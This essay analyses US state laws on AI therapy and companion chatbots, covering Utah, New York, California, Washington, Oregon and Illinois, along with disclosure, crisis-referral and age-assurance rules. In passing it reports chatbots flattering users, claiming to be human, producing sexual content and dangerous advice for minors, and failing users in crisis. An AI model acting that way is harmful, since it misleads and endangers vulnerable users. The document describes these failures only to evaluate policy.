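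Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. It can also ask a court for an injunction, a further fine of up to $2,500 per violation, and an order that the supplier give up money it made by breaking the law. The court may direct that money to injured consumers. A supplier that violates such a court order can be fined up to $5,000 per violation. The chapter gives users no right to sue.

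### The safety policy, and whether it is voluntary

None of these rules requires a chatbot to give good advice, or even to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) deals with safety through an affirmative defence, an argument that defeats a legal claim if the defendant can prove it. To use this defence, a supplier must show that it wrote and carried out a safety policy, filed it with the state's Division of Professional Licensing and was following all of it at the time of the alleged violation. The supplier must also keep records of the models and training data behind the chatbot, its handling of users' data and its continuing work on safety and accuracy.

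The policy must describe the chatbot's purposes and limits and the supplier's procedures on fifteen matters. Licensed therapists must take part in development and review. The supplier must test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also give users a way to report harmful conversations, have a protocol for responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and put users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement figures and profit.

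The defence applies only to claims under the section of Utah's licensing law that covers unprofessional conduct and practising a profession without a licence. A supplier with a perfect policy can still be fined for selling data or failing to disclose that its chatbot is an AI. The defence also does not cover an injured user's ordinary lawsuit over a defective product.

Aldhalimi objects that this arrangement makes the clinical safety measures essentially voluntary. A supplier has to involve therapists only if it wants the defence. It must then describe how they took part, but the law does not define meaningful involvement, so a brief consultation might be enough. Aldhalimi argues that this leaves clinical quality to the developers, even though their users include children, people with serious mental illness and people who have no other care.

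A defender of the law could reply that suppliers who don't file lose a valuable defence. A chatbot that holds therapy-like conversations might count as unlicensed practice, and the defence is the supplier's surest protection against that charge. To use it, the supplier must also prove that it followed the policy. The testing standard is demanding too, since it compares the chatbot with a licensed therapist rather than with no help at all.

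The strength of this reply depends on whether suppliers expect Utah to bring such a case. If a court decided that software cannot practise therapy, the claim would fail even without the defence, and suppliers would have little reason to file. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI raises much the same question under that state's law.

The state also does little checking in advance. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing tells suppliers on its web page *Mental Health Chatbot* that they "may file" a policy. In the division's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026), the supplier certifies that the policy meets the law's requirements, and HB 452 does not require the division to approve it. A court or regulator would probably examine the policy closely only after something had gone wrong. Aldhalimi's objection is therefore largely right about what the law compels, though it understates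 the incentive to comply. Utah could answer most of the objection by allowing suppliers to offer a mental health chatbot only if they have the policy, as New York and California do with crisis protocols for companion chatbots.

### New York's companion law of 2025

New York's governor signed the state's first companion chatbot law, Part U of a budget bill, on 9 May 2025. It took effect on 5 November, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The law covers any "AI companion" designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, whether romantic, intimate or platonic, and does not mention therapy.

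Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a system is an AI companion only if it remembers earlier conversations or preferences to personalise later ones, asks emotional questions the user did not prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer service systems, companies' internal tools, and products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

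New York's law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), bars operators from providing an AI companion unless it has a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When the system detects expressions of either, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 line or a crisis text line. The law does not specify how accurate the detection must be, or what the chatbot should do if the user ignores the referral and keeps talking.

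The other duty is to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must come at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours while the interaction continues. This duty applies even if the user could not mistake the chatbot for a human. The law does not define a continuing interaction, so the effect of the three-hour rule is uncertain. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would see one notice a day.

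Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025), a court can order an operator to stop and impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, which goes into a suicide prevention fund. The maximum for a single violation lasting a year would be about $5.5 million, an amount that could close a small company but that a large one could absorb. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* notes that the law does not explicitly give injured people a right to sue.

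New York's law has no separate duties towards minors. Legislators added those duties in a second law, which the governor signed in October 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

### California's SB 243

California's governor approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author, Senator Stephen Padilla, later called it "a critical first step towards making AI chatbots safer". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. A chatbot can meet this definition without asking emotional questions unprompted, which New York's definition requires.

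California's disclosure rule for adults is weaker than New York's because operators have to say that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and they never have to repeat the notice.

The crisis rule is closer to New York's. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website. Outsiders can therefore compare what companies have promised, which New York's law does not make possible.

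SB 243 adds duties for operators when they know a user is a minor. They must tell the minor that they are interacting with AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A separate clause requires operators to warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Because the other duties depend on what the operator knows, a child who gives a false birth date may receive none of those protections.

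Legislators have since amended the section that contains the disclosure, crisis and child-protection duties, and the governor signed the amendment in September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), the new law also sets time limits on minors' use and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

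From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year and their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, and the office must publish data from the reports.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This private right of action could cost a large company more than New York's daily penalty, because the number of violations can grow with the number of users. But plaintiffs must show that the violation caused their injury. A family suing after a suicide would have to persuade a court that a missing referral made a difference, which is hard to prove for any one person.

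Industry groups have objected to how private lawsuits would work under SB 300, a later bill by Padilla that would replace the duty to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content for minors with a duty to prevent it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which argued that one failure could then make a company liable however good its safeguards were. The committee's analyst replied that, if so, this "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". The industry's argument is weaker against SB 243's crisis rule, which requires an operator to maintain a protocol but does not make it liable for every message the protocol misses.

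### The companion laws of 2026

Other states had passed ten companion chatbot laws by September 2026, but only Hawaii's is in force. Idaho's and Nebraska's take effect on 1 July 2027. Arizona's legislature also passed a bill, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it in June, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a structure that the laws share, with a short set of duties towards all users and a further set towards minors. New York's first law is an exception, and Tobey and colleagues say that Rhode Island's companion law also lacks heightened duties towards minors.

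The laws differ most in the products they cover. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate publicly available AI services that primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not the service is meant to sustain a relationship. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut in this group too. These laws are therefore more likely than New York's to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

States also disagree about how often adults need reminding. MultiState compared the rules in eleven states:

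| States | Repeated reminders for adults | Repeated reminders for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |

Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on 24 March 2026, after it passed the House by 74 votes to 21 and the Senate by 43 to 5. The act requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, to adults as well as children, and from generating anything else that contradicts the required disclosure. Neither New York nor California had such a rule in 2025. Without it, a company could display the disclosure at the top of the screen while the chatbot claimed to be a real person in the conversation below.

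The Washington act also extends the crisis protocol to eating disorders and requires operators to take reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. Operators must publish their protocols and how many referrals they made in the previous year. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection law, which lets injured people sue (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

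Oregon's law, signed on 31 March according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*, follows New York's in its definition of a companion and California's in its disclosure rule for adults and its $1,000 private lawsuits. Its crisis rule is more detailed than either state's. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts and to give the user contact details and a link for the 988 line. For users under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer-support line instead. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise. Operators must publish a yearly count of referrals.

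Colorado and Georgia also require operators to escalate their response when users show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocol to threats of violence against other people. Colorado's law restricts claims that a chatbot is a therapist, healthcare provider, dietitian or lawyer. In August the state's attorney general proposed rules that Tobey and colleagues expect may shape enforcement of the law.

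### What reminders and referrals can change

These laws are based on the assumptions that people will rely on a chatbot less, or more carefully, if it keeps telling them it is not human, and that a person in crisis will use the number it gives them.

There is good reason to doubt that it helps to remind users that a chatbot is not a person. *Governing Artificial Intimacy*, a 2026 paper by Fraser and colleagues quoted in the California committee's analysis, reports that users of companion chatbots are often fully aware, when they reflect, that the chatbots are not real people, but still find the conversations emotionally meaningful. If that is right, these users have no false belief for a reminder to correct. The analysis also quotes a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, who wrote that companies design these products to seem human "despite in-product reminders"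 and that even trained engineers confuse them with people.

Neither passage describes an experiment comparing users who saw reminders with users who did not. Fraser and colleagues' point is about what users know, but a reminder that told them nothing new might still prompt them to stop for the night or call a friend. Reminders might matter more to the minority who are losing touch with reality. The committee cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that psychiatrists had seen dozens of patients with delusions after long conversations with chatbots. A notice every three hours could interrupt such a conversation, or the user could fit it into the delusion. It is hard to justify the three-hour interval on this evidence, or Washington's one-hour interval for children.

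The assumption about referrals is more plausible, because a phone number is useful to someone who did not have it or had not thought of calling. But a referral helps only if the chatbot recognises the danger and the person acts on the referral. If Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis line, as Google says, the referral did not save him. His case cannot show how often referrals fail, since people who call a crisis line and recover seldom appear in lawsuits. Oregon's legislators evidently required a further response because they expected some users to carry on after a first referral.

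California, Washington and Oregon will require companies to report how many referrals their chatbots make, but these counts will not show whether the referrals help users. A rise could mean that more users were in distress, that detection had improved or that the chatbot was raising more false alarms. None of the three states asks companies how many people then contacted a crisis line. California also limits the annual report to listed items, so an operator that measured what users did next could not include the result.

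## The case for special limits on chatbots used by children

Supporters of child-protection laws think a reminder every three hours and a crisis number are too little for a 13-year-old, because they leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. They argue that adolescents are quicker than adults to trust an agreeable voice and worse at judging it, so a state should control how a chatbot behaves with them as well as what it discloses. A child can know that a chatbot is software and still grow attached to it, so disclosure does little about the humanlike design that Megan Garcia described to the Senate or the false intimacy that worries the psychologist Mitch Prinstein. Matthew Raine and his wife, Maria, said in *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, that powerful companion chatbots had reached children "with vastly inadequate protections".

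Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, makes the most detailed case. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the group and its allies argue that companies exploit children's drive for attachment, their tendency to see humanlike technology as human, and their limited ability to tell a simulated relationship from a real one. They call the resulting harms "the direct result of design choices" and say that Meta AI, Character.AI and other chatbots easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice in Common Sense Media's own tests.

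*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The first figure is higher than the 64% of teenagers who told Pew they used any chatbot, so the two surveys probably defined their terms differently. The article also cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

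The argument needs a comparison between teenagers and adults, which none of these figures provides. JCOTS concluded that minors' developmental needs suggest they may be more susceptible, and noted that age affects people's tendency to form intimate relationships with chatbots. But it called the scientific evidence on minors limited. Supporters have a second argument that depends less on such evidence. The law seldom lets children decide for themselves to take the kind of risk an adult can accept in choosing a flattering companion.

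### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York's S9051B/A10379C goes furthest in controlling what a chatbot may do with a child. Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it and wrote it with Attorney General Letitia James, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Bores acknowledged significant opposition from technology and business groups, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported, but no legislator voted against the final bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

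The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that a company may not provide to users under 18. They fall into five rough groups.

| Group | What the chatbot may not do |
|---|---|
| Seeming human | Suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
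| Acting as a friend or authority | State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure; present outputs as its own opinions or emotional appeals; raise the user's emotions unprompted; simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation |
| Holding attention | Flatter the user or behave sycophantically; put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails |
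| Remembering | Use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before |
| Dangerous content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and appropriate adults; produce or facilitate sexually explicit material |

Several of these rules bear directly on mental health. The ban on implying a professional relationship prohibits a chatbot from posing as a teenager's therapist, which the state's first companion law did not mention. The rule on opinions and flattery is harder to apply. If a chatbot tells a pupil that her second draft is better than her first and that she has clearly worked hard, each remark may break the rule. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the wording raises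 questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can answer some of these questions in regulations.

The memory rule may make chatbots less safe for children. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, LaCasse reported, but the act forbids using the information and does not mention keeping it. It also makes no exception for protecting the child. If a girl writes about self-harm on Monday, the chatbot is apparently barred from considering that on Wednesday, when she asks something that would look harmless from anyone else. California's new law avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory.

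Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals cannot sue under it. She can seek an injunction, damages, the return of money and profits, and up to $25,000 for each violation. She can also ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost an AI company more than the fines if it had to retrain a model. Her office must run a website for complaints. A company cannot use its terms of service to escape liability, and a court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability.

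### Whether New York has banned companion chatbots for minors

New York's act allows companies to offer chatbots to children if the chatbots lack the features it forbids. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in conversation, a description that fits ChatGPT. Research and technical tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects, and similar exemptions apply to customer service systems and businesses' internal tools. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that the bill bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and does not target general-purpose assistants, but the text supports neither statement.

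For an app like Character.AI, though, the new law may be close to a ban on use by minors. It forbids unprompted emotional questions to minors and most memory of earlier conversations with them, two of the features that define an AI companion under New York's first law. A company would therefore have to remove much of what makes the product a companion before offering it to minors. Teenagers will probably still have access to plainer versions of general-purpose chatbots. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would ban companion chatbots for minors outright.

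### California from AB 1064 to Adam's Law

California's governor rejected Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 before signing another bill on children and chatbots. AB 1064 would have stopped companies from making a companion chatbot available to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. These included sexually explicit conversation, excessive sycophancy, encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, and offering a child mental health therapy without the direct supervision of a licensed professional. Adam Raine's parents were among those who campaigned for the bill, according to Wolffe's *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*.

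Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, the same day he approved SB 243 (DLA Piper, 2025). In his veto message, he called the behaviours abhorrent but wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. He added that adolescents had to learn to use AI safely and evaluate its answers, and that the state could not prepare them by keeping them away from it.

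Most of the dispute was about the words "foreseeably capable". A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that ordinary weight-loss tips could count as encouraging an eating disorder that the user had never mentioned. It also gave the example of a seven-year-old asking ChatGPT about Santa, since the bill would have penalised a chatbot for putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. Supporters could reply that the legislature had already narrowed the bill to what it considered the most harmful behaviours. Newsom's objection was still reasonable, because developers cannot predict everything a language model will write, and a cautious company might well have excluded everyone under 18 rather than try to prove that its chatbot could not give a bad answer.

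Common Sense Media and OpenAI then backed a ballot initiative on the subject, but halted it in favour of ordinary legislation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, built on the initiative's framework. Legislators set AB 2023 aside on 30 August 2026, as LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows. SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

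Adam's Law asks what a company has done to reduce the risks, where AB 1064 asked what its chatbot might conceivably do. The text, reproduced by GovBuddy, sets these main duties for companies that allow children to use their companion chatbots:

- From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them.
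- From the same date, a child may use the company's chatbots for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications must be off, and so must memory of past conversations, though the memory rule is looser at 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.
- The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be human or conscious, simulating romantic interest, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.
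- An independent auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before the company's first public release if that is later, and every two years afterwards. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

One clause comes close to banning chatbot therapy for children. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent its companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and falls under both the Food and Drug Administration's medical device rules and the federal health privacy law. AB 1064 would also have allowed chatbots supervised by a licensed therapist, but this clause has no such exception.

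When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the act requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if this would not endanger the child, or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. CalMatters reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat, but left out the crisis line option. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

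Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. According to digests published by CalMatters (2026), earlier, tougher versions of the bill included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, allowed punitive damages and required the attorney general to report publicly on the audits each year. Under the final act, the public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, and the attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause. Two of the bill's supporters, Children Now and Encode, had urged legislators to strengthen it. OpenAI supported the law, which it said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

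Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap between the old duties towards minors and the new ones. It deletes those in SB 243, and California statutes usually take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, but the replacement duties begin in July. In the first half of 2027, companies will not have to give minors in California a three-hour reminder unless another law requires it.

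Newsom signed 12 other bills on children's online safety the same day. One imposes a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, and another expands the state's rules on checking ages.

Gluck called the California and New York laws the most comprehensive so far and thought other states might copy either. New York's rule is easier to state but harder for any company to obey completely, because an operator apparently breaks it if a chatbot with good safeguards flatters a child even once. In California, the operator can argue that its measures were reasonable.

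### How a company finds out who is a child

Age assurance takes several forms. The simplest is attestation, in which users type in a birth date. This reveals little about them, but they can easily enter a false date. With estimation or inference, software guesses a user's age from evidence such as behaviour on the platform. Inference requires nothing from users, but the company may have to analyse what they do or write. Verification relies on a document such as a driver's licence, which is harder to fake but reveals the user's identity to the company.

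Any age check can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors, and even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors and that a check misjudges 5% of each age group. It would let five minors into the adult version and put 45 adults in the children's version. Those adults would probably have to show a document to get the adult version. Errors are also likely to cluster around the legal threshold, because a method that is typically off by two years cannot reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Neither New York's act nor Adam's Law sets a maximum error rate or requires companies to publish their error rates.

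In New York, a company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Until the attorney general's regulations take effect, a company must use a reasonable method of determining age that guards against evasion. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information immediately after trying to determine the user's age and may not use it for anything else, unless another law requires it to keep the data. Deletion protects users, but it may leave regulators with little evidence of how often the checks were wrong.

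The law firm Fox Rothschild points out that this goes further than most companion chatbot laws, which protect minors only if a company knows or has reason to believe that they are under 18. New York's act defines a protected minor as one whose age the company actually knows, but it also forbids the twelve features for any user whose age the company has not checked. These provisions can work together, because a company must check ages but does not break the law if a permitted method wrongly identifies a child as an adult and the company does not know better. The Business Council, an employers' group, called the provisions contradictory in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which was about an earlier version.

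Privacy is the more serious objection. To keep children away from certain features, a company has to check adults' ages too, and many adults tell chatbots things they would not want linked to a licence or a photograph. Some may stop using chatbots as a result, including people who wanted to discuss their mental health anonymously. Courts have also had to consider how age checks affect adults' freedom of speech. In *S 9051/A 10379* (2026), the CCIA asked legislators to lay the New York bill aside, and the Business Council warned that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools.

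James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, has replied that age assurance can be strong and "privacy-protective", in a statement published by the New York State Senate. New York's rules on deletion and anonymity partly support his claim. California takes a different approach in AB 1043, a 2025 law that Common Sense Media welcomed in *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025). Under AB 1043, an operating system or app store sends the chatbot company an age bracket, so the company need not see an identity document. If the bracket depends on a birth date that someone typed into the device, however, it will be accurate only if that person entered the date truthfully.

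A company can also avoid checking anyone's age by giving all its users the children's version. Adam's Law explicitly allows this, and New York's act has the same effect, since a company that offers none of the twelve features doesn't need to check ages. Adults would then lose the chatbot's memory of personal matters and, in New York, its opinions. Few companies are likely to choose that for a product they sell to adults.

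### What companies have done on their own

Companies had begun to treat teenagers separately before these two laws took effect. Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s in October 2025, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Such measures depend on identifying teenagers, so they share the weaknesses of age assurance. Companies can also withdraw voluntary measures at any time.

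There is little outside evidence on whether these safeguards work. JCOTS described one study of how chatbots respond to adolescents' mental health emergencies, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2%. That difference supports Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors. But the study measured the quality of chatbots' answers, and a teenager who gets past an age check may never use the safer version. JCOTS also cited research suggesting that safeguards can fail in long conversations, which a brief test would miss. In August 2026, JCOTS concluded that commercial chatbots lacked independent, verifiable safety testing and effective safeguards.

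Supporters of legislation therefore point to social media, where JCOTS found that companies' voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective. Padilla said that California was acting to prevent "another repeat of the social media disaster". In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a suit in which states accused it of knowingly damaging teenagers' mental health, CalMatters reported. The comparison is a fair reason not to rely on promises that nobody outside the company can check, although a settlement does not prove the accusation and a chatbot is a different product from a social media feed. California's audits, despite their limited publicity, are a direct response to the lack of outside checks.

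### Adults and the age limit of 18

The same Virginia study points to a problem with laws that protect only minors. JCOTS found documented emotional harms associated with chatbots among adults as well as minors, and it cited more than 50 cases of psychological crisis that the *New York Times* had recorded within a year. It did not oppose extra protection for minors, but its first recommended principle for Virginia's legislators was to reduce extreme harms for all users. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36, is suing Google over his death.

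This objection is stronger against some of New York's twelve prohibitions than others. An adult may reasonably want a chatbot that remembers last week's conversation, gives opinions or plays a character, and a state that banned all of these would override a choice adults normally make for themselves. It is much harder to explain why the act bars companies from providing a 17-year-old with a chatbot that promotes suicide or discourages the user from seeking help, but does not give an 18-year-old the same protection. New York's first companion law still requires a crisis protocol for the 18-year-old, but only if the chatbot meets that law's narrower definition of a companion.

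## The case against the state laws

Critics of the therapy bans argue first that reserving therapy for licensed professionals helps only people who can find one. Much of the country has too few. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration estimated in 2024 that about 122 million Americans lived in areas short of mental health professionals. Aldhalimi cites a figure that about 40% of adolescents who need mental health care receive no treatment. In California, nearly one-third of residents live in an area with too few providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

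### A ban adds no therapists

The Illinois act provides no money for treatment. Nevada's law requires the state to publish advice on finding care, but this does not make more appointments available. A ban can also remove an existing service quickly. Within two weeks of the Illinois act becoming law, Ash, an app marketed as "the first AI designed for therapy", was blocking users in the state. They saw a message, quoted in Rinehart's (2025) *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, that Illinois was still working out its policy and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois". Aldhalimi suggests that people have taken up AI for mental health support partly because it is accessible and affordable. These advantages matter most to people who cannot get or pay for a therapist.

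Supporters of the bans do not dispute the shortage. Padilla's office mentioned it in a statement promoting a bill to restrict AI therapy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of the same bill, attributes the rapid growth in chatbot use for mental health problems to both an overburdened care system and the spread of AI tools. Supporters can reply that a shortage of treatment does not make whatever is available a treatment, and that doctors still need a licence in a rural county that has too few of them.

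This reply is convincing if chatbots do little good or much harm, which is a question for clinical trials. It also depends on what people use after a product is withdrawn. Illinois residents can still use ChatGPT, and if Ash's former users switched to it, the ban moved them from a product built for therapy to one that was not. If they instead called a friend or joined a waiting list, the ban worked roughly as its sponsors hoped. Some companies may also stay in the state by describing their products differently. The blogger levon003, in *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, expects that companies could present some therapy products as interactive self-help tools, which the act exempts. Users would then lose less but also gain less protection.

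In *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits* (Vargas, 2026), therapists and AI developers say that AI could still serve as a support tool. Rhode Island's law allows for this, but Illinois's does not. A chatbot that works alongside a therapist doesn't help people who have no therapist, so the objection about access remains. Conditional laws such as Utah's largely avoid that objection because they leave the chatbots on the market.

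### Software that the FDA has reviewed

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates some mental health software. Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The definition excludes software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle that has no connection to a disease. An app that claims to treat depression therefore generally needs the FDA's authorisation, while an app that offers similar exercises for relaxation usually does not.

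The FDA can clear a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It has another route for new kinds of device that pose a low or moderate risk, and it requires full approval for the riskiest. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a smartphone app that gives lessons and exercises to adults who are taking antidepressants for major depression. People wrote the lessons in advance, so a trial can test the same material that patients later receive. A generative chatbot composes each answer as it goes, so good answers in a trial give less assurance about later ones. The FDA had not authorised any mental health devices that use generative AI when its digital health advisory committee met to discuss them in November 2025.

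Aldhalimi objected that Illinois law treats a vetted device as being as risky as an unvetted one. At that point the objection applied mostly to future chatbots, but it may already matter for older software, because the act's central clause covers all therapy, not only therapy through AI. Read literally, the clause could apply to an app like Rejoyn, since no licensed professional conducts the lessons. But a court might well decide that a prescription app is a product and not a therapy service.

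The Illinois act may treat a tested product worse than an untested one. Its exemption for self-help material covers only material that does not claim to offer therapy. A company that has won FDA authorisation to treat depression will want to advertise the treatment, and would then probably lose the exemption. If the company had tested nothing, it could call its chatbot a self-help tool and argue that it is exempt. The act therefore gives companies little reason to pay for trials.

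Supporters could answer that even when the FDA has found a device safe and effective for a stated use, a state may still want a clinician in charge of the patient's care. That would justify requiring a prescription or a clinician's supervision, but not ignoring the FDA's review. Legislators in Rhode Island, Maine and Vermont seem to have accepted this point, since their later bans all make some allowance for products that federal agencies have reviewed. The earlier bans in Illinois and Nevada make none. The objection is a good reason to amend those two laws, but not to oppose therapy bans in general.

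### What clinicians have to work out for themselves

Most of the clauses in the Illinois act apply to therapists rather than software companies, and many therapists already use AI. Aldhalimi cites an American Psychological Association survey of 1,742 psychologists in which 56% had used AI to assist their practice in the previous year. In Illinois, each of them would have to decide whether a given use was lawful. Aldhalimi points out that clinicians are rarely trained on these tools or involved in designing them, yet a wrong decision can lead to a fine, discipline by a licensing board and possibly a malpractice claim.

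The decision is harder when the AI is part of an electronic health record system. A hospital or clinic usually chooses the system, and Aldhalimi notes that clinicians may not know which AI tools it contains. Suppose a system drafts a psychologist's session notes and marks patients who seem depressed. Illinois allows the first function, subject to its consent rule, but the second appears to involve detecting a mental state, and the act forbids psychologists from letting AI do that. The act does not restrict psychiatrists, so a psychiatrist could use both functions.

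The act defines AI broadly, and levon003 worries that its ban on detecting emotions and mental states could also make ordinary moderation software unlawful in online communities that mental health professionals run. Some of this software infers what the writer of a post intends. If levon003 is right, a psychologist who moderates a support group might have to switch off a filter that identifies posts by people in danger, which probably nobody who voted for the act wanted. levon003 also expects that therapists will have to tell clients about even minor tools, such as email search. That seems to overstate the burden, since the act requires notice and consent only when a therapist records or transcribes the session.

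The state laws also complicate work for psychologists who treat clients in several states. The Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact (PSYPACT) lets psychologists treat clients in other participating states, mainly by video or telephone. By 2026, 46 jurisdictions had enacted it, and it was in effect in 43 of them. Illinois and Nevada both participate. A psychologist may therefore be allowed to use a tool with a client in one state but not with a client in another.

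Aldhalimi predicts that clinicians who are unsure what the law allows will avoid AI even where it is legal, and that this could hinder efforts to relieve burnout and staff shortages. Licensing boards may not help much, because they are often made up of practising clinicians and members of the public who lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system. These predictions are plausible, but Aldhalimi doesn't count how many clinicians have given up a lawful tool because of the act.

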